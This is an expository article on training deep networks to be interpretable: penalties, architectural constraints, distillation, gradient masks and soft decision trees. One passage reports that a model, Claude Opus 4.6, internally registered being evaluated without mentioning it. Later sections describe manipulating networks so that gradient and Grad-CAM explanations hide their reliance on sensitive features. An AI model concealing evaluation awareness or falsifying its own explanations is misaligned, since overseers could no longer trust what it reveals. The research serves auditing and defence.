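# Training deep networks to be explainable, by constraint and by distillation

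## What it means to build an explanation into a network

Inherently interpretable deep learning means training a neural network so that people can read an explanation of its output from the network's own computation. Researchers also call such networks ante-hoc, self-interpretable or explainable by design. The more common practice is to train a network for accuracy alone and then apply a separate method to explain its outputs, which produces post-hoc explanations. Researchers disagree about whether built-in explanations deserve more trust than post-hoc ones, and about whether building them in reduces accuracy.

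### How a network learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

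The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. For classification, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change if one weight moved a little, calculated for every weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of examples, and repeats this many thousands of times.

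(The same calculus works on inputs. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel measures how strongly the score reacts to a slight change in that pixel, and a good many explanation methods start from there.)

The ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two bird classifiers that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one relies on the bird's plumage and the other on the branch behind it. So the gradient never pushes the weights towards an arrangement that a person could follow. Anyone who wants such an arrangement has to build that requirement into the loss, the form of the network, or a second model that the network learns to copy.

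### Penalties and architectural constraints

A penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows when the network breaks some desired property. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the company Guide Labs, give the general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 P_1 + \lambda_2 P_2 + \dots + \lambda_k P_k$$

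The task loss is the same as in ordinary training. Each interpretability term P measures one kind of violation, and its weight λ sets how much that violation counts against accuracy. Suppose one setting of the network's parameters has a task loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.50, while another has a task loss of 0.23 and no penalty. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.205 and 0.23, so training favours the more accurate network. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.25 and 0.23, so training favours the network with no penalty. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so the finished network can still break the property somewhat, or break it on inputs unlike those in training.

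An architectural constraint leaves no such slack, because it restricts the form of the network and so holds whatever weights training finds. If a network's last step is a plain sum of five numbers, every output it produces is a sum of five numbers. In *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call it "weak interpretability" when the interpretable part contributes only indirectly, for instance through the loss during training, and "strong interpretability" when that part helps to produce the output itself.

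"Strong" can mislead here, because the architecture guarantees the form of the explanation but not its meaning. Each of the five numbers might combine unrelated patterns. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that computing contributions in a separate structure does not by itself make them meaningful. Without further constraints, they can encode spurious correlations or shift unstably from case to case. Many designs therefore combine a constrained architecture with penalties that tie its parts to something a person would recognise.

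### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) aimed to use it for compression, getting the performance of a large network from a small one. They started from the observation that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information that an ordinary label, such as "BMW", does not. For example, a photograph of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

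The trouble is that a well-trained teacher's probabilities sit so close to zero and one that the differences among the wrong answers barely affect the loss. So Hinton and his co-authors divided all logits by a temperature T before the softmax. If the student's logits are z, its softened probability for class i is

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and the teacher's softened probabilities p come from its own logits v in the same way. Take teacher logits of 10, 5 and 1 for BMW, truck and carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0001. At T = 5 they are 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11, and the student now has something to imitate. The full loss is a weighted average of imitation and ordinary training on the true label y, where H stands for cross-entropy:

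$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

The factor T² keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes. The gradient of the imitation term with respect to logit z<sub>i</sub> is (q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)/T. At high temperature, with N classes and both sets of logits centred on zero, q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub> is roughly (z<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>)/(NT), so the gradient shrinks like 1/T², and multiplying by T² cancels this. By the same approximation, distillation at high temperature amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly.

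On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 test errors and a smaller, unregularised one (the student) made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's softened outputs, at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, but only 14 after they raised a single number, its bias towards answering "3". They chose the correction that gave the best test performance, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

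Distillation alone doesn't make a network explainable, because the smaller student can still be opaque. It can help when the teacher supplies rules or explanations to copy, or when the student has a form that people can read. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes the second case, in which a "white-box" model is trained to mimic a network's input-output behavior and serves as its explanation. That explanation is built in if the white-box model replaces the network in making decisions. If the network still makes them, the explanation is post-hoc and has the weaknesses of other post-hoc explanations.

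### What goes wrong after the fact

Madsen and colleagues catalogue those weaknesses and argue that each arises because training never made the explanation valid. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to detect, for example, whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Perturbation methods blank out part of an input and record how the output changes. If training included no blanked inputs, part of that change only reflects how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen if the word or object were gone.

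Post-hoc methods can also reveal something about how a network works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal values in words, and a further model to reconstruct the values from the description. The training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Even so, during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated cases where the model internally registered that it was being evaluated but didn't mention it, and the researchers corroborated the audit findings with independent methods. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reporting that individual neurons, long thought too muddled to study one by one, are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".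 If that holds widely, ordinary training produces more legible structure than advocates of built-in explanation tend to assume. Those advocates can still argue that guaranteed legibility is more valuable than legibility that arises by chance.

### Does a readable model have to be a worse one?

Much of the case for building explanations in goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings such as courts and hospitals, and use models that need no separate explanation. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so as long as anyone still needs the model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the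 user can't tell which.

A model can closely match another model's outputs without using the same variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the scores with a simple model that depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't. She doesn't claim to know whether COMPAS depends on race, only that ProPublica's model can't show that it does.

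She also calls it a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. She compares COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors, with a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two have similar error rates. She expects similar results elsewhere because finite data usually permit a large set of models that predict about equally well (statisticians call it a Rashomon set), and a large, varied set probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a suspicion more than a theorem, and concedes that finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expertise.

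Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. It is weaker for pixels and words, where she could cite mainly early image classifiers that she had helped to develop. The logical argument also has a gap. A narrower question, such as how far a score would fall without a particular word, can have an exact answer that reproduces nothing else about the model, even though nobody can compress a whole network into a faithful summary.

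*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses how requiring interpretability affects accuracy, without defining interpretability. Let 𝓗 be all the models a learner could pick, and 𝓗<sub>I</sub> the subset that somebody judges interpretable. A learned model's error rate is the sum of the approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and the estimation error, which is the extra error from missing that best model because data is limited. Restricting the learner to 𝓗<sub>I</sub> can never reduce the approximation error, and may increase it by excluding the best model. It may well reduce the estimation error, because fewer candidates leave less room for overfitting. With plenty of data, the estimation error is small, so the constraint has little effect on accuracy if a good interpretable model exists and lowers accuracy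 otherwise. With moderate data, the constraint can improve accuracy.

They also show that a constraint can make learning computationally harder. Their example is a formula made of three "and" clauses joined by "or", which is short enough to read. No efficient algorithm can always learn such formulas in that form, unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists think are different are actually the same. If the learner can instead write the same function as a long series of three-way "or" clauses joined by "and", the problem becomes tractable, but few people would want to read the resulting formula.

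The analysis assumes that someone fixes 𝓗<sub>I</sub> without looking at the training data, so it suits architectural constraints better than penalties computed on training examples. It doesn't estimate how much accuracy is lost in practice. One recent measurement goes against Rudin. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, and an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature had an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper calls the difference a "real accuracy cost", though it is small, and whether it matters would depend on the decision at stake. For language models, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says transparency has historically meant simple models too limited for the task, but finds signs in recent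 designs that transparency and capability "need not be mutually exclusive".

### Five conditions, and a toy model

All of this leaves open what a built-in explanation has to do to count as one. Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions, and a made-up network shows what each comes to. The network scores photographs for "goldfinch". It first computes how strongly each of three named concepts is present, then multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a residual that it computes separately from the image and that belongs to no concept. For one photograph the sum looks like this:

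| Part of the sum | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow body | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Black wings | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Long bill | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.3 |
| Logit for "goldfinch" | | | 2.8 |

*Nativeness* requires that the variables in the explanation be used to compute the output. This example meets the requirement because the logit is the sum of those variables. A side panel that displayed "black wings: 0.8" would not meet it if the logit were computed without that value, even if the display were accurate.

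*Agreement* means that the change in output predicted by the explanation matches the observed change, within a stated tolerance, when someone edits a variable. Suppose someone sets the black-wings activation to zero. According to the table, the logit should drop by 1.2, to 1.6. If the logit is a plain sum, this prediction is exact. If the network instead fed its concepts through another hidden layer, the logit might drop by only 0.7, and the table would be wrong by 0.5. Agreement covers only edits to the variable itself. Repainting the wings in the photograph makes the network recompute everything, so the logit could change by a different amount.

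Such a test means little without *validity*, which requires the edit to keep the network in a state that training covered. Zero is a valid activation for black wings because many training birds don't have them, but 50 is outside the range seen in training. Similarly, covering the wing in an input picture with a grey square is valid only if training included pictures with grey squares.

The remaining conditions concern the names. *Interpretation* requires that "black wings" accurately describe what the variable encodes. Suppose most goldfinches in the training photographs were sitting at garden feeders, and the variable also rises when a feeder is in view. The arithmetic in the table is still correct, and setting the variable to zero still lowers the logit by 1.2, but the label is wrong. Information that a concept variable carries beyond its name is called leakage, and a network can meet all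 three preceding conditions and still have it.

*Coverage* requires the named parts to account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest to be reported. One simple measure is absolute size, by which the three concepts supply 3.5 of 3.8, or 92%. If the residual were 30 instead of 0.3, the decomposition would still be exact but would explain very little of the prediction.

An additive architecture satisfies nativeness and agreement by construction, but interpretation and coverage depend on what the network learns in training. Users of the definition choose the tolerance and the required share themselves. The definition is deliberately narrow. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for specified questions and do not claim that people can understand the entire model. In the toy network, how the pixels lead to "yellow body: 0.9" remains as obscure as in any other network.

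Guide Labs also has a commercial stake in the definition. *Guide Labs*, a company profile from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, lists access to interpretable models as the firm's product. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) present a platform that runs on the firm's own model, Steerling-8B, and invite other companies to become partners. The people who wrote the five conditions therefore also market a product designed to meet them, though that doesn't make the conditions wrong.

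The eight attempts described below to build explanations into networks differ mainly in where the constraint acts and what the explanation consists of. Two use penalties, one to stop a network from using the wrong inputs and one to keep it close to a small decision tree. Another trains the network to learn from a teacher that supplies rules or explanations. Three image-classification designs constrain the architecture so that the prediction is computed from named concepts, from comparisons with training examples, or as an exact weighted sum of the input. The last two are language models. One has nearly all its weights at zero, so that researchers can trace the few remaining connections. The other, Steerling-8B, combines an additive architecture with penalties and about 33,000 named concepts.

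## Penalising a network for using the wrong inputs

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised networks for relying on inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. One of their motivating cases was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital and had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had better outcomes in the data because they had received better care. Testing the model on data from the same records would not have revealed the error.

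### The input gradient and the penalty

The input gradient measures how strongly the output changes when each input changes slightly. For a photograph, the gradient has the same shape as the photograph, so it can be displayed as a heat map. It is also fast to compute, which matters because the training program has to recompute the explanations at every step. On a laptop, the gradient took 0.000045 seconds per digit image, while LIME, a popular post-hoc method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the responses, took 1.54 seconds.

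A person supplies a mask A, in which A<sub>nd</sub> = 1 means that input d should be irrelevant for example n. The loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the network gives to class k for example n, and y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second takes the input gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over classes, keeps only the entries under the mask, and squares them. The third is a standard term that keeps the network's weights θ small. Examples without a mask add nothing to the middle term, so people can annotate only part of the data. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradient on irrelevant inputs because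 nobody knows in advance how large it should be on relevant ones.

A simple network might diagnose illness from a chest X-ray reduced to two inputs, each +1 or −1. Input x<sub>1</sub> is +1 if there is a shadow on the lung, and x<sub>2</sub> is +1 if the film carries a certain hospital's tag. In the training data, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. The network computes a score s = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and a probability of illness p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). Network A has weights 1 and 2, and network B has weights 3 and 0. Both give a sick patient in the training data a score of 3, a probability of 0.953 and a cross-entropy of 0.049, so ordinary training does not favour B.

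Suppose someone masks the tag. With two classes, the masked gradient is w<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2p), which is −1.81 for A and zero for B. Squaring A's gradient gives 3.28, so with λ<sub>1</sub> at 0.015, the penalty adds 0.049 to A's loss, doubling it, and adds nothing to B's. When a sick patient arrives from another hospital with a shadow but no tag, A gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, and misses the illness, while B still gives a probability of 0.953.

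(The factor 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5, so in the two-class case this penalty vanishes exactly on the decision boundary. Ross and colleagues preferred the summed form because its results were slightly more stable.)

The usual way to choose a penalty weight, by accuracy on held-out validation data, fails here because those data normally contain the same false cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about the same size, as they are for network A above. In most of their experiments, that meant a λ<sub>1</sub> of 1,000. Being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger weight made the penalty outweigh the cross-entropy so heavily that the network guessed at random.

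### Planted cues

The method was tested on datasets built with a false cue in a known location. In Decoy MNIST, each handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test digits scored 55% on the decoy version. With the squares masked, its accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

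Another dataset combined four measurements of iris flowers with thirty measurements of breast tumours, so that either group could predict the label. The network's accuracy averaged 92% on test data, and 81% once the flower measurements were removed. After training with a penalty for using those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In later experiments, the penalty again worked on planted cues but barely changed accuracy on photographs of skin. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports that it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% on digits with decoys and from 58.3% to 89.4% on pictures of clothing with decoys, in both cases to about what the same network reached without decoys. Accuracy went from 93.0% to 94.2% on one test set of skin images and from 88.4% to 88.1% on the other. Unlike most false cues in real images, a grey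 square in a corner is easy to mask completely, and nothing else in the picture reveals its shade.

Making a mask also requires someone to know what the false cue is. For data without masks, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. The first trains normally. For each training example, the program then makes a mask that marks every input whose gradient is at least about two-thirds as large as the largest one, and the second model trains with this mask. The program adds the inputs with the second model's largest gradients to the mask for the third model, and so on, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the model whose explanations are most sensible.

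They tried this on small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Models trained normally learned the corner rule every time. A second model, barred from using that rule, learned the top-row rule, and a third, barred from both, did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, the second model recovered normal accuracy without anyone pointing out the decoy squares, though by the last round some models had begun to use them again. The procedure doesn't show which model is right. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high from round to round, but test accuracy was unstable.

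### Why a constraint can save data

Masks can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. On the coloured images, a network with every pixel masked except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while an unconstrained network needed almost 10,000. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) give a theory of this effect in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*. They treat an explanation as any quantity computed from a model and an input, such as the input gradient, and a constraint as a statement about which values are acceptable. Keeping only the models whose average violation, measured by φ, is at most τ reduces the full set of models 𝓗 to a smaller set 𝓗<sub>φ,τ</sub>.

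Suppose there are n labelled examples and k examples with explanations, and let h be the model in the permitted set that fits the labels best. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{err}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}\big) + 2R_n\big(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau+\varepsilon_k}\big) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the error of the best model that meets a slightly stricter constraint. R<sub>n</sub> is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on n examples, and therefore how much they can overfit. The slack ε<sub>k</sub> is needed because k examples give only an estimate of how well a model meets the constraint on new data. As in Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy's analysis, a smaller set of models overfits less but may exclude the good ones.

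For linear models, the reduction in complexity is easy to compute because the gradient is the weight vector. If there are many inputs spread evenly over a sphere, keeping that vector within an angle τ of a known good direction multiplies the complexity by about sin τ. An angle of 0.1 radians, or roughly six degrees, therefore reduces complexity about tenfold. Since complexity falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, the constrained model needs about a hundredth as many labels to reach the same complexity.

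The result is weaker for networks with one hidden layer. If the network has m hidden units and a total output weight of at most B, Pukdee and colleagues' bound improves on the standard one only when τ is below 2B/(3m), so a network with more hidden units needs a tighter constraint. They also assume that every input has a reference gradient and that the network's gradient matches it almost everywhere, but a mask covers only some inputs, and only at the training examples.

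Their experiments support the concern. On new data, networks trained with a penalty much like Ross's had gradients that matched the reference less closely than those of networks trained with an alternative method. That method alternates between fitting the labels and moving to a nearby model that satisfies the constraint. Computing the training step for the gradient penalty also took 2.5 times as long as for the ordinary loss, which they suggest is one reason such constraints have not been widely adopted.

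### A flat gradient is not an unused input

The X-ray example has a third solution. Network C computes the score x<sub>1</sub> + 2c(x<sub>2</sub>), where c(x<sub>2</sub>) is 2x<sub>2</sub> cut off at −1 and +1. Two hidden units are enough to build it. For a sick patient with a tag, the score is 3 and the cross-entropy is 0.049, as before. But c is flat when x<sub>2</sub> is below −0.5 or above 0.5, so the gradient on the tag is exactly zero at both values that occur in the data, and the penalty is zero too. C and B are therefore equally good by both measures. But if the tag is removed, C's score falls from 3 to −1, and it misses the illness just as A did. The gradient therefore fails Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition for removing the tag, which is the edit of most interest here.

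Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, produced such networks on purpose. They took classifiers already trained on tables of personal data, such as income, credit and criminal records, and trained them further with a penalty on the gradient for one sensitive feature, such as sex, race or age. The penalty is nearly the same as Ross's but uses the absolute size of the gradient of the loss. On the income data, the gradients ranked gender among the five most important inputs for an average of about 1,985 people in the training set before the further training, and 0.1 afterwards. Gender also dropped in the rankings of five other explanation methods, including LIME. Test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points across the datasets.

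Dimanov and colleagues checked whether the manipulated networks had stopped using the feature, in which case the low gradient would not be misleading. They compared them with other networks trained with the feature held constant for everyone. The manipulated networks were more accurate, which suggests that they still used the feature. This evidence is indirect, and the manipulation changed between 7% and 19% of test predictions, so it altered the models' behaviour as well as their gradients. It is still enough to show that a regulator can't take a small gradient as proof that a model doesn't use a feature.

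With image classifiers, the manipulation can replace the explanation with a map chosen in advance. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three standard classifiers with a penalty on the distance between their explanation maps and the chosen map. (The same kind of penalty can train a student network to copy its teacher's maps.) One target map highlighted the border of every photograph, regardless of where the object was. For Grad-CAM, a method that builds its heat map from gradients at a late layer, this succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, depending on the classifier. In another version, they tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. The swap worked well on one classifier and almost never on another. Across all the manipulations, the classifiers'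 top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

Heo, Joo and Moon tested whether one of the manipulated classifiers now relied on different image regions or had only changed its map. They altered regions in order of importance and measured how much the prediction weakened. When they followed the original map, the manipulated network's prediction weakened almost exactly as the original network's had. When they followed the new map, it weakened less than when they picked regions at random. So the network still relied on the old regions, and the new map was false.

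*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) agrees that people should not use common explanation methods as proof of a fair decision process, but proposes a repair. Realistic photographs make up a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network's behaviour away from that surface hardly affects its accuracy, so a manipulator can change it freely. The repair keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. Estimating the surface takes a lot of computation for large photographs, and the repair would do little for a yes-or-no input like the hospital tag, which has no realistic values between yes and no. Averaging gradients over many noisy copies of an image also offers some protection. When Heo, Joo and Moon tried to fool a method that does this, the classifier's accuracy, measured by how often the correct answer was among its top five,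 fell by around 10 points.

### Changing the input instead of measuring the slope

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Juyeon Heo, Piratla and colleagues later found the same gap in networks that nobody had tried to manipulate. They analyse a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth functions to data, and prove that moving the forbidden input can still shift the prediction even if the slope in that direction is exactly zero at every training point. The shift becomes small only if the fitted function is very smooth. In a neural network, people can generally impose smoothness only on all inputs at once, which also weakens the effect of the useful ones.

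Their remedy is to change the forbidden inputs during training and penalise the worst result:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, m<sub>n</sub> is the mask, ε is a change to the masked inputs, and κ limits its size. In the X-ray example, a κ of 2 allows a change large enough to remove a tag. Network C's worst loss for a sick patient is then 1.31, while B's stays at 0.049, so this loss distinguishes the two networks. With a κ of 0.4, the search would stay on the flat part of C and find no increase in the loss.

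The search also gets harder as the number of forbidden inputs grows, so Heo and colleagues combined it with the gradient penalty. They made a harder Decoy MNIST, in which half of each picture, on a side that varies, is a decoy that gives away the label. They also used photographs of diseased leaves, skin images in which a coloured patch appears only beside harmless lesions, and a small set of everyday photographs with marked backgrounds. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with accuracy on the worst group of examples in brackets.

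| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 (10.5) | 71.3 (54.8) | 77.3 (55.9) | 96.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 (46.2) | 72.4 (68.2) | 76.4 (60.2) | 88.3 |
| Worst-case changes | 67.6 (51.4) | 79.8 (78.5) | 78.7 (64.4) | 93.8 |
| Both | 96.9 (95.8) | 79.4 (76.7) | 79.6 (67.5) | 94.6 |

The gradients help explain the first column. Under the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had shrunk both. A related method of worst-case training left a decoy gradient of 6.7, but this was only a twentieth of the digit's. The absolute size of a gradient is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on an input compared with the others.

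The averages hide a drop in accuracy on cancers in the skin images. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method did better, with 69.6% on the harmless lesions and 70.4% on the cancers, but few doctors would accept a nine-point loss on cancers in a screening programme in exchange for better accuracy on harmless lesions.

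Others have replaced the gradient with a different explanation. *Right for Better Reasons* objects that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary, and constrains influence functions instead, which estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrain a network's average response to an input over its whole range. To compute the partial dependence of a model f on a feature, they set the feature to one value for every example in the data, average the outputs, and repeat for other values:

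$$PD(f, x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_k,\, x_{-k}^{(i)}\big)$$

where x<sub>k</sub> is the chosen value and x<sub>−k</sub> stands for all the other inputs of example i. For network C, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the average score is 2 with a tag and −2 without, so the curve exposes at once what the gradient missed. Dimanov and colleagues had used the same kind of curve to examine their manipulated networks.

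Claes and colleagues work with numerical predictions and assume that an expert knows the shape of the expected curve, but not necessarily its parameters. For example, concrete gains strength roughly with the logarithm of its age. The loss is (1 − λ) times the ordinary squared error plus λ times the squared distance between the network's curve and the expected one. Training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the expected curve's unknown parameters. On the concrete data, this method reduced errors most when training samples were few, and the advantage disappeared as samples became plentiful.

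The constraint helped most when it also covered inputs outside the range of the training data. In one test, networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old had to predict the strength of older samples. Constraining the curve at the ages in the training data helped somewhat with 100 samples, but with fewer it either didn't help or made the predictions worse. Constraining it at evenly spaced ages over the full range brought the errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. The same thing happened when networks learned to predict the acidity of lakes and rivers from sites with low alkalinity and were tested on the rest. The extra points need no labels, only a belief about the curve, and even a vague belief considerably reduced the errors outside the training range.

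The method is slower than ordinary training because each point on the curve requires running the network on many examples. Averaging over examples can also hide a feature's effect. If a feature raises the output by 2 for half the examples and lowers it by 2 for the other half, its partial dependence is flat even though it affects every prediction. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining a separate curve for each example, which would catch this, but they have not yet tried it.

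## Making a network imitable by a small decision tree

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A small tree gives a person a procedure they can follow by hand to get from the inputs to the output. A gradient penalty can steer a network towards the right inputs, but it doesn't provide such a procedure.

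Small trees usually predict less well than networks. Every question divides the training examples, so the learning program has few left when it chooses the questions near the bottom, and those questions tend to fit accidents of the data. Researchers have tried two ways around this. They can distil a network into a tree and use the tree, or they can keep the network but train it so that a small tree can imitate it. (Distillation can also run the other way, from readable rules into a network.)

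### Trees that learn from networks

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree whose branching points, or inner nodes, send each case both ways with certain probabilities. Inner node i has a filter w<sub>i</sub>, which holds one learned weight per input, and a bias b<sub>i</sub>. The probability of going right is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

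The number β makes the choice sharper. If the filter and bias add up to 2, the probability of going right is 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.998 when β is 3. Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed probability Q for every class, which training adjusts but which doesn't depend on the input. Multiplying the branch probabilities along the way to a leaf gives P<sup>ℓ</sup>(x), the probability of arriving there. If T<sub>k</sub> is the target probability for class k, the loss is

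$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^{\ell}$$

(The paper's formula has an extra logarithm, which would have to be taken of a negative number, so the form here follows the paper's description in words.) This loss is smooth, so gradient descent can train all the nodes together, whereas ordinary tree-learning programs choose one question at a time. The targets combine the true labels with the network's probabilities.

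Training tended to get stuck when a node sent almost every case the same way, because the sigmoid σ is nearly flat there and the gradient almost vanishes. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty that grows as a node's average split moves away from half and half. They halved the penalty's strength at each level down the tree, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom.

The tree makes its prediction from the leaf with the highest probability, and the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all leaves is slightly more accurate, but in a tree of depth eight the explanation would then include 255 filters instead of eight.

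On handwritten digits, a tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when distilled from a network with 99.21% accuracy. Distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network. On records of the game Connect Four, it raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On capital letters described by simple numerical measurements, it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the networks used for distillation.

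Some of the filters are easy to read. In a smaller digit tree, one node near the bottom separates only 3s and 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. The first filter in the Connect Four tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. But each digit filter has 784 weights, so a path through eight of them involves more than 6,000 numbers, and training does not ensure that every filter is as easy to read as these.

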